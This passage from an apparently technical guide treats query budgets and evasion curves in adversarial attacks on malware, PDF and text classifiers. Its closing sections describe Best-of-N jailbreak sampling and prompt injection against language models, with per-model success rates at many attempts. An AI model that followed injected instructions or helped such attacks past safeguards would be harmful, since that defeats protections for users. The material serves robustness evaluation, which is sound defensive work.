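But suppose the logs show that 37 of the programs evaded both defences. Then 4 evaded only A and 18 evaded only B. McNemar's test uses just these 22 programs, because the ones with the same result against both defences don't show which is stronger. If A and B were equally strong, each of the 22 would be as likely to evade one as the other. A split at least as uneven as 4 to 18 would occur only about 0.4% of the time, which is strong evidence that A is better.

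With the same totals but only 20 programs evading both defences, the split would be 21 to 35, and the p-value would be about 0.08. Readers need the result for each program to distinguish these cases, because the two evasion rates are the same in both.

Evaluators can compare whole curves with a paired bootstrap. They draw 230 programs at random from the original 230, allowing repeats, and recompute the difference between the two curves at every budget. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the difference varies with the choice of programs. They must include each drawn program's results against both defences, or they lose the benefit of pairing.

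The attack's random choices cause further variation, which evaluators can measure by repeating each run with different seeds. Ten runs on each of 230 programs are not equivalent to 2,300 independent tests. If every program either always evaded or never did, nine of the ten runs on each program would add no information. The interval around 18% would still extend about 5 points on each side, but treating all the runs as independent would give only 1.6 points. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by averaging the runs for each program and then calculating the uncertainty across programs.

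Repeating a run to measure variation is also different from giving the attacker another try. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on two handwritten-digit classifiers trained to resist attacks. They ran it 50 times on each image, with up to 20,000 queries per run, and counted the image as a success if any run worked. An attacker would need a budget of a million queries per image to do the same, so the result belongs at one million on the curve, not 20,000.

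All these calculations assume that the results for different programs are independent. They aren't if the attacker reuses features that worked on an earlier program, or if the defence's answers depend on queries from earlier attacks. If the results for every pair of programs had a correlation of just 0.01, an evaluation with 230 programs would be only as precise as one with 70 independent programs, and the interval around 18% would extend about 9 points on each side instead of 5.

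Resetting the attack and the defence before each program restores independence, but a real service may not reset between attacks. To measure what happens without resets, evaluators can repeat the entire evaluation several times, with the programs in a different random order each time. Each full pass then counts as one observation, so running 230 programs in a single order gives only one observation.

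### What to record for each run

The log should start with the detector's output for the unaltered program, which shows whether the detector classified it correctly before the attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the published code for Bandits, an earlier image attack, skipped a preparation step when selecting the images that the classifier got right, so it attacked the wrong set. After correcting the mistake, they measured a failure rate of 2.0% on VGG-16-BN, compared with 8.4% in the original paper.

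The log also needs the query count at the first "benign" answer, or at the end of the run if there was none. Counting queries at the detector is more reliable than using the attack's own counter, which may miss a few calls. *Linear Proposal Operators and Stochastic Search Geometry in SOMA and Differential Evolution* (2026) takes this approach with optimisation algorithms, passing all evaluations, including those used to set up the first candidates, through code that enforces the exact limit.

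The log should record why each run stopped, such as a success, the cap, a crash, a lack of donor features or a block by the defence. Without that reason, a run that ended after 60 queries can't be placed on the curve beyond that point. The log should also record the attack's own rules for giving up. Hansen, Tušar and colleagues (2016) treat these rules as part of the algorithm in *COCO*, a companion paper on how to run the platform's experiments. They note that numerical optimisation software often stops too early by default, while evolutionary algorithms often stop too late.

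With the seed, others can repeat the run and pair it with runs against other defences. *Linear Proposal Operators and Stochastic Search Geometry in SOMA and Differential Evolution* derives every seed from one published number together with the problem, the repetition and the budget. Runs at different budgets therefore use different random numbers, and a short run can't be expected to match the beginning of a long one. An evaluator who wanted them to match would leave the budget out of the seed calculation.

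If the defence changes over time, the attack's seed isn't enough to reproduce a run. The log also needs to include the defence's own seed, the models in use and the number of queries the defence had already received. If the first 199 programs used 100 queries each and the defence was never reset, it has already received 19,900 queries when the 200th program's count starts at one.

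## How the query cap changes a comparison

With complete logs, evaluators can compute the evasion rate at any budget up to the cap, but published comparisons often give it only at the cap. A lower or higher cap might reverse the ranking of two attacks or two defences. Averages such as queries per success also change with the cap, even when the attack and the detector stay the same.

### When two curves cross

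Suppose evaluators try two attacks on one detector. Attack A starts adding common donor features with its first query. Attack B uses its first few dozen queries to find which features the detector responds to, then exploits them.

| Queries allowed | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 2% |
| 50 | 48% | 30% |
| 100 | 55% | 55% |
| 200 | 58% | 75% |
| 500 | 60% | 85% |

Evaluators would correctly report that A is better by 18 percentage points if they stopped at 50 queries, and that B is better by 17 points if they stopped at 200.

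At a cap of 50 queries, a program that would have evaded at query 51 counts the same as one that would never have evaded. Between 50 and 200 queries, A gets another 10% of the programs through and B another 45%, which nobody could have predicted from their rates at 50.

Measurements at two query caps are sometimes enough to rule out a crossing between those caps. An evasion curve never falls, so between 200 and 500 queries A's rate is at most 60%, its value at 500, and B's is at least 75%, its value at 200. B therefore leads throughout that range. A could in principle catch up beyond 500 queries, because the detector still flags 40% of the programs that A has altered.

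The same test applies to the results of Rosenberg and colleagues at 100 and 200 queries, if each attack's pair of results lies on one rising curve. With random calls, the attack with scores had reached 69% by 100 queries, while the label-only attack had reached 42% by 200, so the label-only attack was behind at every budget from 100 to 200. With benign-like calls, the attack with scores had reached 85% by 100 queries and the label-only attack 88% by 200. The label-only attack could therefore have been ahead at some budgets between the two caps, although it was behind at both.

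### Text attacks at 2,000 queries

An attack's lead over another can depend heavily on the query cap. In *TextHacker*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. An attack counted as a success if it changed the label while altering fewer than 25% of the words.

The TextHacker paper compares its own attack with four others. TextHacker, HLBB and TextHoaxer use only the classifier's labels. They first swap words at random until the label changes, then try to reduce the number of swapped words. The other two, a genetic algorithm (GA) and particle swarm optimisation (PSO), also use the classifier's scores. Each keeps a population of altered texts and improves it over many rounds.

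On IMDB film reviews, GA and PSO did much worse than the label-only attacks at budgets up to about 2,000 queries. With more queries, their success rates climbed quickly and got closer to TextHacker's, but stayed below it. The gap at 2,000 queries therefore overstates TextHacker's advantage for an attacker who can make more queries.

The slow start is largely due to the size of the population. With 30 texts and at least one query per text in each round, 2,000 queries allow at most 66 rounds. Yu and colleagues reran four of the attacks with populations of 4 and 30. The table gives the success rates against BERT, a widely used language model, under the same 2,000-query cap.

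| Attack | Feedback | Main comparison | Population of 4 | Population of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | Scores | 50.9% | 88.2% | 35.5% |
| PSO | Scores | 60.3% | 75.6% | 47.3% |
| HLBB | Labels | 77.0% | 65.3% | 77.0% |
| TextHoaxer | Labels | 78.8% | – | – |
| TextHacker | Labels | 81.5% | 81.5% | 80.6% |

GA comes last with a population of 30 and first with a population of 4, but with the smaller population it changed 9.4% of the words on average, compared with 3.4% for TextHacker. Yu and colleagues adjusted the population sizes of GA and PSO for the main comparison, and GA's 50.9% came with 5.0% of the words changed, which looks like a compromise between success and small changes. Under the 25% rule alone, GA with a population of 4 would have beaten TextHacker. A ranking at 2,000 queries therefore depends on how the evaluators tuned each attack for that budget.

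The same cap can also be tight for one kind of input and generous for another. On MR, a set of film-review sentences averaging about 20 words, PSO outperformed TextHacker against BERT at 2,000 queries, by 74.4% to 73.1%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, PSO trailed by 21 points. Yu and colleagues lowered the cap to 500 for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and PSO led on all three collections. For malware, 500 queries may be a lot or a little, depending on how many features the attacker may add and how many it adds per query.

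### Success rates without a stated budget

Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, survey 20 black-box attacks on image classifiers and set out what a study has to specify before anyone can compare its success rate with another. They use three switches, each set to 1 if the study imposes the condition and 0 if it doesn't:

- w_c: the classifier must give the wrong label.
- w_q: the attack must finish within a query budget q.
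- w_ε: the altered image must stay within a distance ε of the original.

Suppose an attack turns an image x with the correct label y into x′, using q_adv queries. It succeeds if

(C(x′) ≠ y or w_c = 0), w_q (q − q_adv) ≥ 0 and w_ε ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where C is the classifier. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images for which all three hold. Setting w_q to 0 reduces the middle condition to 0 ≥ 0, which is always true. With w_q at 1 and everything else fixed, the success rate for increasing values of q traces the same kind of curve as F(n). In a malware evaluation, the rules on permitted changes would take the place of the distance limit.

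The survey compares two attacks on Inception v3, an image classifier. It reports a success rate of 92.2% for Square Attack (the Square Attack paper gives 92.9%) and 100% for ZO-ADMM, or 98% in its table of results. Only Square Attack had to keep its changes to the image within a fixed distance, so the two rates measure different things and don't show that ZO-ADMM is stronger.

Mahmood and Rathbun's survey lists Square Attack and ZO-ADMM as having no query budget. This is doubtful for Square Attack, because Andriushchenko and colleagues stopped each run at 10,000 queries, which counts as a budget under the survey's definition. Every experiment stops at some number of queries, and if a study doesn't state that number, readers can't tell where its success rate belongs on the curve. For ZO-ADMM they can't estimate it either, because the survey's table gives no average query count.

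According to the survey, only 5 of the 20 attacks had results for a fixed query budget, and only QEBA and SurFree had results that met all three conditions. SurFree succeeded on 90% of images within 500 queries, while QEBA succeeded on at least 80% within 10,000 queries under a very tight limit on changes to the image. Because SurFree had a smaller budget and QEBA had a harder task, the percentages don't show which attack is better. The switches record whether a study set a budget, but readers also need the value of q.

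### Averages that move with the cap

An average can depend heavily on the cap, as in the earlier log of ten programs, where eight evaded detection after 1, 2, 2, 4, 7, 15, 40 and 90 queries and two failed.

| Measure | Cap of 10 | Cap of 50 | Cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion rate | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Mean queries among successes | 3.2 | 10.1 | 20.1 |
| Median queries among successes | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
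| Total queries spent per success | 13.2 | 31.6 | 45.1 |
| Average height of the curve | 34% | 56% | 64% |

The mean number of queries among successes can only rise as the cap grows, because each new success took more queries than all the earlier ones. A better attack can therefore have a worse mean. Suppose a second attack gets the five easiest programs through in the same number of queries as the first and never succeeds on any other. It does no better than the first attack on any program and worse on three, yet its mean stays at 3.2 whatever the cap, while the first attack's rises to 20.1.

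Total queries per success includes the queries used in failed runs. At a cap of 100, the eight successful runs used 161 queries and the two failed runs used 200, for a total of 361 queries for eight evasions.

The median among successes also changes with the cap. The smallest budget at which half of all the programs have evaded is a steadier measure. In this log it is 7 queries at all three caps, and raising the cap further would not change it. If fewer than half of the programs evade within the cap, evaluators can report only that this budget is above the cap. The measure also gives no information about the harder half of the programs.

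The area under the curve, divided by the cap, gives the curve's average height. It equals

1 − (average queries spent per program) / n_max,

where each failure counts as n_max queries. At a cap of 100, the average program used 36.1 queries, so the average height is about 64%. This would be the evasion rate across a group of attackers whose budgets were spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the horizontal axis is logarithmic, the stretch from 1 to 10 queries gets as much weight as the stretch from 10 to 100, and the average height from 1 to 100 falls to 46%.

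Some studies average the evasion rate over several query caps, so the result depends on which caps they use. For the ten programs, the average is 70% over caps of 25, 50, 75 and 100, but 49% over caps of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Without the list of caps, readers can't tell whether a low average comes from a strong defence or from many small caps.

### Seven malware defences at up to 500 queries

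Rashid and Such plotted evasion curves for four moving target defences and three other defences, with n_max running from 0 to 500.

| Defence | How it answers | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD | Combines the answers of 20 variants of one network | Makes new variants when idle |
| Morphence | Uses the most confident of 4 variants of one network | Makes new variants after 1,000 queries |
| MTDeep | Uses a game-theoretic strategy to choose among 5 networks | In these tests, always used one network |
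| StratDef | Chooses strategically among models of different types | May use a different model for each query |
| Majority voting | Takes the most common answer from StratDef's models | Nothing |
| Veto voting | Answers "malware" if any of StratDef's models does | Nothing |
| NN-AT | Uses one network trained partly on evasion attempts | Nothing |

The next table gives the results of the query attacks. The averages cover all seven defences, and the peak is the highest rate each attack reached.

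| Collection | Black-box average | Black-box peak | Gray-box average | Gray-box peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 72% | 99% | 84.6% | 99% |
| SLEIPNIR | 69% | 91% | 91% | 94% |
| AndroZoo | 90.3% | 100% | 79.6% | 100% |

An average evasion rate over seven defences may not be close to the rate for any one of them. On DREBIN, the black-box attack evaded StratDef and veto voting only about 20% of the time. The average across all seven defences was 72%, so the attack's rate against the other five must have averaged about 93%. DeepMTD and MTDeep were among the weaker defences, and in practice they hardly changed. DeepMTD makes new models only when nobody is querying it, so it makes none during an attack.

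StratDef's results also changed greatly with the kind of attack. On AndroZoo, the black-box transfer attack, which gets one try per altered program, evaded StratDef less than 1% of the time. The query attack must have evaded it at least 32% of the time, since the average evasion rate over seven defences, including StratDef, was 90.3%, and the rates for the other six could not exceed 100%. The two attacks also differ in method and in the denominator of their evasion rates, so the extra queries may not account for all of the difference. Still, an evaluator who had tried only the transfer attack would have greatly overestimated StratDef's robustness.

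### An inconsistency in the gray-box averages

Rashid and Such write that the gray-box query attack has a higher average evasion rate than the black-box one, by about 20%. That is roughly true on SLEIPNIR, where the gray-box average is 22 percentage points higher, but it is 12.6 points higher on DREBIN and 10.7 points lower on AndroZoo. The claim and the figures are the same in their 2023 preprint and the 2025 version.

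The gray-box and black-box averages may cover different query caps. The text describes the gray-box figures as averages over all defences and all values of n_max, but the black-box figures only as averages over all defences. If the black-box figures come from the largest cap alone, they would be higher than averages over all caps. This could explain the AndroZoo result, but it would make the SLEIPNIR result harder to explain, because there the gray-box average is much higher despite including the small caps.

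SLEIPNIR's gray-box average across every defence and cap is 91%, which is oddly close to its peak of 94%. Even if the attack had reached 94% against the other six defences at every cap, it would have had to average 73% against veto voting, which Rashid and Such describe as still robust on this collection.

The SLEIPNIR and AndroZoo averages may have been swapped in the text. If so, the gray-box attack leads on all three collections, by 12.6, 10.6 and 0.7 points, and the SLEIPNIR average is well below its peak. This is a guess, but the extended results that Rashid and Such posted online may be enough to check it. Whether or not the two were swapped, the gray-box average across the three collections is about 8 points higher, not 20.

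### Average queries and the advantage at low caps

Rashid and Such also plot the average number of queries needed for evasion against the query cap, n_max. The black-box attack averaged fewer than 100 queries against most defences on DREBIN and AndroZoo, and fewer than 150 on SLEIPNIR. The gray-box attack averaged fewer than 80 on DREBIN, and its average on SLEIPNIR was 44% lower than the black-box attack's.

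If these averages cover only successful runs, as the description suggests, they can't exceed the cap, so an average below 100 queries is informative only where n_max is above 100. Even then, a budget of 100 might achieve a lower evasion rate than a larger one. In the log of ten programs, successful runs average 20.1 queries at a cap of 100, but only 60% of the programs evade detection with a budget of 20, compared with 80% with a budget of 100.

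Rashid and Such report a "strong correlation" between n_max and the evasion rate. An evasion curve can't fall as n_max increases, so the useful information is where each curve rises and by how much.

Morphence performed slightly better than the other moving target defences against query attacks, especially when the query cap, n_max, was low. On DREBIN, any such advantage must be limited to small caps, because StratDef was clearly stronger overall against the black-box attack. An evaluation with a cap of 500 could therefore miss Morphence's advantage, and one with a very small cap could make Morphence look like the best choice for everyone.

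Rashid and Such credit Morphence's results to its changing behaviour and varied models. But Morphence changes its models only after 1,000 queries. If the query count carries over from one program to the next, a run of 50 queries has about a 5% chance of including a change, compared with 50% for a run of 500. The changes are therefore unlikely to explain an advantage at low query caps. Three of Morphence's four models had been trained on evasion attempts, which may explain more of the advantage.

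Morphence also has a relatively high false positive rate (the share of benign programs it wrongly flags), and veto voting has a much higher rate than most of the defences. A detector that flags programs more readily is harder to evade. One that flagged every program would have an evasion rate of zero at every query cap, but it would be useless. Comparing evasion curves is therefore fair only if the detectors have similar false positive rates.

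### Choosing a cap

The caps in the studies discussed so far range from 100 queries to a million, and a ranking such as the one in BlackboxBench holds only for the query budget used to produce it. Reusing an earlier study's cap makes the results easier to compare, but the cap may still be unrealistic.

For a realistic cap, evaluators can start from what stops the attacker. The total number of queries available is the smallest of three numbers:

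- the attacker's money divided by the price per query
- the available time multiplied by the permitted query rate
- the number of queries before the defender blocks the attacker.

A service might charge $2.40 per 1,000 queries, as Clarifai did, and accept 500 a day, as VirusTotal's free interface does. An attacker with $10 and a week could afford 4,166 queries but would have time for only 3,500. If the operator blocks the account after 200 queries, that becomes the limit, which leaves 20 per program if the attacker has ten programs to disguise.

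Yu and colleagues give blocking as a reason to care about query budgets, but they explain their caps of 2,000 and 500 by task difficulty rather than by an estimate of when a real service would react. The caps are reasonable for comparing attacks on those tasks, but results under them are weaker evidence about what an attacker could do to a deployed system.

Defenders rarely know exactly when they would notice an attack. If they can estimate the probabilities, they can weight the evasion curve by them. Suppose a defender blocks half of all attackers after 10 queries per program, 30% after 50 and 20% after 100. With the curve from the ten programs, the expected evasion rate is

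0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.2 × 80% = 62%.

This is an average over a list of caps, but here the weights are justified. The calculation assumes that blocking doesn't depend on how well the attack is going, so it would be wrong for a defence that notices difficult programs sooner because the attacker sends more unusual versions of them.

Attackers may also choose to stop before anyone blocks them. An attacker who has many malicious programs and doesn't care which ones get through would want to use as few queries per evasion as possible. In the log of ten programs, a cap of 2 is best for this attacker, because 19 queries produce three evasions, an average of 6.3 queries each. At a cap of 100, each evasion takes 45.1 queries on average. But an attacker who needs one particular program to get through has a reason to continue to the limit.

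### One cap or the whole curve

A single cap makes sense when the evaluation concerns a particular threat. If a service blocks accounts after 200 queries, its operator has little use for the evasion rate at 10,000. Committing to the cap before testing also prevents evaluators from searching for the budget that most favours their own method. In the invented example, the inventor of attack A could otherwise choose 50 queries and the inventor of B could choose 200, and both could give plausible reasons.

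Evaluators can also tune every attack for a single cap, for example by choosing GA's population size. To produce a fair curve for such an attack, they need to tune and run it separately at several budgets.

An evasion rate at one cap is of little use to a reader who faces a different limit. An attacker's query budget may change if a service changes its prices or the attacker finds a way around a rate limit. Up to the largest cap tested, the whole curve lets readers look up the rate at the new budget, check whether the ranking changes and calculate any of the averages described above.

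Testing at larger caps takes more queries, mostly on programs that are hard to disguise. In the log of ten programs, raising the cap from 50 to 100 takes another 140 queries and produces one more evasion. On a paid service, the extra queries can force evaluators to test fewer inputs. Because of the cost, Yu and colleagues used just 20 texts when they attacked Amazon's commercial sentiment classifier with a cap of 2,000. TextHacker succeeded on 15 of them, two more than each of its two rivals.

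When the detector runs on the evaluators' own machines, queries cost little, so the evaluators can run each attack well past the realistic cap, mark that cap on the curve, and report the evasion rate there as the main result. They should then describe the rest of the curve as exploratory and explain why they chose that cap, so that readers with different prices, limits or defences can choose their own.

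## The shape of the curve when cases differ in difficulty

Most evasion curves rise quickly and then slow down. This may be because the attack gets weaker with each query, or because the easy programs have already got through, leaving only the hard ones. The two explanations imply different evasion rates at a larger query cap. To choose between them, evaluators need to know what shape of curve each would produce.

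### The same chance for every program

In the simplest model, every query succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of the program and of what happened before. The evasion rate at n queries is then

F(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

as it was for a defence that answers at random. The curve flattens only because fewer programs remain. Of those that do remain, the same share p evades at each query.

Evaluators can check this by dividing evasions by queries in each part of the log. In the earlier log of ten programs, the first ten queries per program total 66 and include five evasions, or 7.6%. Queries 11 to 100 total 295 and include three evasions, or 1.0%. Ten programs are too few to prove much, but a drop like that in a large evaluation would rule out a single p.

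### Easy, hard and impossible programs

Suppose instead that half of the programs have p = 0.2, 30% have p = 0.01, and 20% can never evade. The evasion rate is

F(n) = 0.5 (1 − 0.8ⁿ) + 0.3 (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

The table compares this mixture with a set of programs that all have p = 0.103, the mixture's average.

| Queries allowed | Mixture | Every program at p = 0.103 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
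| 10 | 47.5% | 66.3% |
| 20 | 54.9% | 88.6% |
| 30 | 57.7% | 96.2% |
| 100 | 69.0% | >99.9% |
| 1,000 | 80.0% | >99.9% |

Between 20 and 30 queries, the mixture's curve gains less than 3 percentage points. In an evaluation with 230 programs, that means six or seven evasions, compared with about 109 in the first ten queries. The true ceiling is 80%, but the curve would look flat on a plot, and evaluators who stopped at 30 queries might report that the attack peaks at about 58%. By then, nearly all the easy programs have evaded. Slightly more than half of the remaining programs are hard, and the rest are impossible.

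The curve for the mixture is lower than the single-p curve at every budget above one query. The same holds for any set of programs that differ in difficulty, because extra queries add nothing for programs that would have evaded anyway and little for those with a tiny p. An evaluator who measured only the single-query rate and applied the simple formula would therefore overestimate the evasion rate at larger budgets.

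A logarithmic horizontal axis makes the slow part easier to see. The mixture gains 37 points between 1 and 10 queries, 22 between 10 and 100, and 11 between 100 and 1,000. On this axis, the apparently flat stretch from 20 to 30 takes up less than a fifth of the distance between 10 and 100.

### A continuous range of difficulty

Real programs are unlikely to fall into three neat groups. A common alternative is to assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a / (a + b). When a is below 1, many programs have a p close to zero. Averaging the probability of n failures over this distribution gives

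F(n) = 1 − B(a, b + n) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The share of programs that have not evaded is also a simple product:

1 − F(n) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1).

After n failed queries, the average p among the remaining programs is a / (a + b + n). With a = 0.4 and b = 4, it starts at 9.1%, then falls to 2.8% after 10 queries and to 0.4% after 100. The average falls because the easier programs have left the group, even though no program has become harder.

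Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply this model to repeated attempts at getting harmful answers from language models. For large n, they show that

1 − F(n) ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] n⁻ᵃ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of failures falls as a power of n, which is much slower than the exponential fall for a single p.

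The failure rate falls as a power of n because of the programs with p near zero. After n queries, nearly all programs with p well above 1/n have evaded, and nearly all those with p well below 1/n have not. Under the Beta distribution, the share of programs with p below 1/n is roughly proportional to (1/n)ᵃ. With a = 0.4, about 40% of the programs that fail at one budget therefore still fail at ten times that budget. The failure rate is 59% at 10 queries, 26% at 100, 11% at 1,000 and 4% at 10,000.

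A small a therefore means slow progress at large budgets. Feng and colleagues' formula for the budget needed to reach a target implies this, although they write at one point that risk grows rapidly when a is small. If the attack has succeeded on 73.6% of cases at 100 queries, reaching 95% takes about 6,400 queries with a = 0.4 and about 800 with a = 0.8.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result that doesn't depend on the Beta distribution. If the density of p near zero behaves like pᵃ⁻¹, the failure rate eventually falls as n⁻ᵃ. Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so a power-law tail is evidence about how many very hard cases there are.

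### Where the hard programs show

The first few queries give little information about the hard programs. Suppose the hard 30% in the mixture had p = 0.001 instead of 0.01. The evasion rate at 10 queries would be 44.9% instead of 47.5%, a difference of six programs in 230, which could easily arise by chance. At 100 queries it would be 53% instead of 69%.

In general, the curve around n queries depends mostly on programs with p near 1/n. To learn how many programs need about a thousand queries, evaluators have to run the attack for about that many queries on the programs that resist it.

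Evaluators don't need to make that many attempts on every program. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, suggest always making the next attempt on the case with the fewest successes so far, and breaking ties by choosing the case with the fewest attempts. They also calculate how evaluators who already knew every p would divide a fixed number of attempts to estimate success within k attempts as precisely as possible. By their formula, cases with p = 1/(2k) should get the most attempts. For k = 100, that is 0.5%.

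An attack that stops at its first success already does something similar, because easy programs use few queries and hard ones use many. Evaluators can fit the Beta model to that attack's query log. A program that first evaded at query t contributes B(a + 1, b + t − 1) / B(a, b) to the likelihood, and one still flagged after n_max queries contributes B(a, b + n_max) / B(a, b). The best-fitting a and b maximize the product of these contributions.

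### Malicious PDFs and a search that learns

*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) provides a useful test of the independent model because one of its attacks satisfies the model's assumptions and another does not. The researchers attacked two detectors of malicious PDF files, PDFRATE and Hidost, using only the detectors' labels. The attacker inserts, deletes and replaces objects in a file at random, taking new objects from benign PDFs. Enough random changes will break the file's malicious function, so the attacker uses a sandbox to check whether it still works. A series of changes succeeds if the detector accepts the file while it is still malicious.

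The simpler attack, BiRand, starts every series from the original file. It uses the sandbox to find the last version that is still malicious and submits only that version to the detector. Each query is therefore a fresh draw with the same p for a given file, as the independent model assumes. Against PDFRATE, BiRand needed 1,048 series on average.

The other attack, EvadeHC, uses the answers to guide its search. In each round it generates 20 series of changes and estimates how many changes it took to get the file accepted and how many to break it. It keeps the five series in which the file was accepted earliest relative to when it broke. The next round starts from a point three quarters of the way to where the file broke.

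EvadeHC's first round is equivalent to 20 BiRand series, so at BiRand's average rate it would succeed about 2% of the time. If later rounds were no better, EvadeHC would need about 52 rounds on average. It usually needed three to six, though a few cases took up to 19. The chance of success must therefore have risen sharply as the search went on. The saving in queries was smaller, because EvadeHC submits several versions from each series. BiRand typically made two to four times as many queries as EvadeHC.

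This kind of learning should be visible in the curve. If attempts are independent, each query is expected to bring no more new evasions than the one before, however widely p varies between programs. A curve that clearly steepens after a slow start therefore can't come from independent attempts. EvadeHC's curve probably steepens, because its first round should rarely succeed.

A curve may also flatten because the attack really is slowing down. The gray-box attacker described earlier adds the most common benign features first, so its later queries add less useful ones, and any attack with a limited set of options may eventually run out. Evaluators can distinguish this slowdown from differences between programs by running the attack several times on each program with different random seeds. If the same programs take a long time in every run, they are hard for this attack.

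Dang and colleagues found that some PDFs were harder than others. Against PDFRATE, EvadeHC needed at most 494 queries for most files and up to 786 for the rest. The harder files had received higher maliciousness scores from PDFRATE. The attacker never saw these scores, but evaluators could use them to predict which files will need more queries.

The difference in difficulty looks small. 786 is only 1.6 times 494, whereas the hard programs in the mixture need 20 times as many queries as the easy ones. This is partly because the 500 files were selected to work with the tool that modifies them. Every file eventually evaded both detectors, so the set contained no impossible cases.

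The reported figures are averages over ten runs, and averaging also obscures much of the variation between runs. If each EvadeHC round had a constant 22% chance of success, single runs would often end after one round or last more than ten, but about three quarters of the ten-run averages would still fall between three and six rounds.

BiRand's figures vary less from file to file than averaging ten runs would explain. According to an appendix, BiRand needed approximately 1,500 queries for most files and up to 1,837 for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with the average of 1,048 series, since each series uses one query. And if every file had a true average of 1,500, about 110 of the 500 files would have ten-run averages above 1,837 by chance. The published figures may therefore also average over groups of files, in which case the files differed more in difficulty than the figures suggest.

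Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter and limited each attack to 2,500 queries. When they lowered PDFRATE's detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.35, EvadeHC's evasion rate fell to 35% and BiRand's to 5%. If every file had the same p, BiRand's 5% would imply an average of about 49,000 queries per file. But the files probably differ, in which case the 5% reflects only the easiest ones and gives almost no information about the others.

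### Repeated attempts against language models

Attacks on language models can come closer to independent trials than most malware attacks. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request once and comply the next time. In a Best-of-N attack, the attacker submits many random variations of the same request, for example with altered capital letters, and needs only one to work. If the attacker doesn't use earlier answers to choose later variations, each attempt is a new random draw. In these attacks, a case is one harmful request, an attempt is one query, and a separate classifier usually judges whether the answer was harmful.

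Kazdan and colleagues state that their method requires such fresh draws. It doesn't cover attackers who rewrite a prompt in response to earlier refusals, just as the independent model doesn't cover EvadeHC.

When evaluators make m attempts on a case and c of them succeed, they can estimate the probability of at least one success within k attempts as

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the record are all failures. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate for three attempts is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the simple formula gives 49%, which is too low on average because it ignores the uncertainty about p. The curve for the whole test is the average of these estimates over all cases.

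The estimator works only for k up to m, and only if evaluators make all m attempts, even after one succeeds. Evaluators who stop at the first success have to use the direct count F(n) instead.

The definition of success can reverse the direction of the curve. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a case as a success only if all k attempts succeed, since an attacker may want a prompt that works reliably. For a case with p = 0.9, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is almost 100%, but that of ten successes is 35%. A rate "at 10 attempts" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluators say which rule they used.

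Differences in p between cases can also reverse the ranking of two attacks as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues compared random changes to the text with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write suffixes that get past safeguards. On 159 harmful requests to GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better with one attempt, but the random changes were ahead by the 15th. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%. ADV-LLM's early lead came from requests on which it worked often, but its p was near zero on more requests than with the random changes.

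### Prompt-injection results at several numbers of attempts

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page. Some developers now publish the success rates of these attacks at more than one number of attempts. VentureBeat compared developers' documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts in tests of coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score, and Google had published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3.

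The table collects figures from several tests. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's report on its system card of February 2026. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Muse Spark and Opus 5 come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and the Opus 4.8 figure comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

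| Model | Test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% at 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 |
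| Muse Spark | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | – | 16.5% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | – | 5.5% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | – | 2.0% at 15 |

Gray Swan is a security firm that tests AI models. Its results at 10 and 15 attempts may come from different sets of attacks, so the fall from 33.6% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5 may not measure progress on a single test.

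No row with two or more non-zero rates fits a single p. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had a 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would be 38% after 10 attempts, close to the measured 33.6%, but 99% after 100, where the measured rate is 63%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a constant 3.1% chance would give a 38% success rate after 15 attempts, almost twice the measured rate. Some scenarios must be much harder than others, unless later attempts were weaker than the first.

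### Extrapolating beyond the largest budget tested

If attempts are independent, a model of how p varies can predict the curve beyond the measured budget. Feng and colleagues fit a and b to the results of n attempts per case, then scale the remaining failures:

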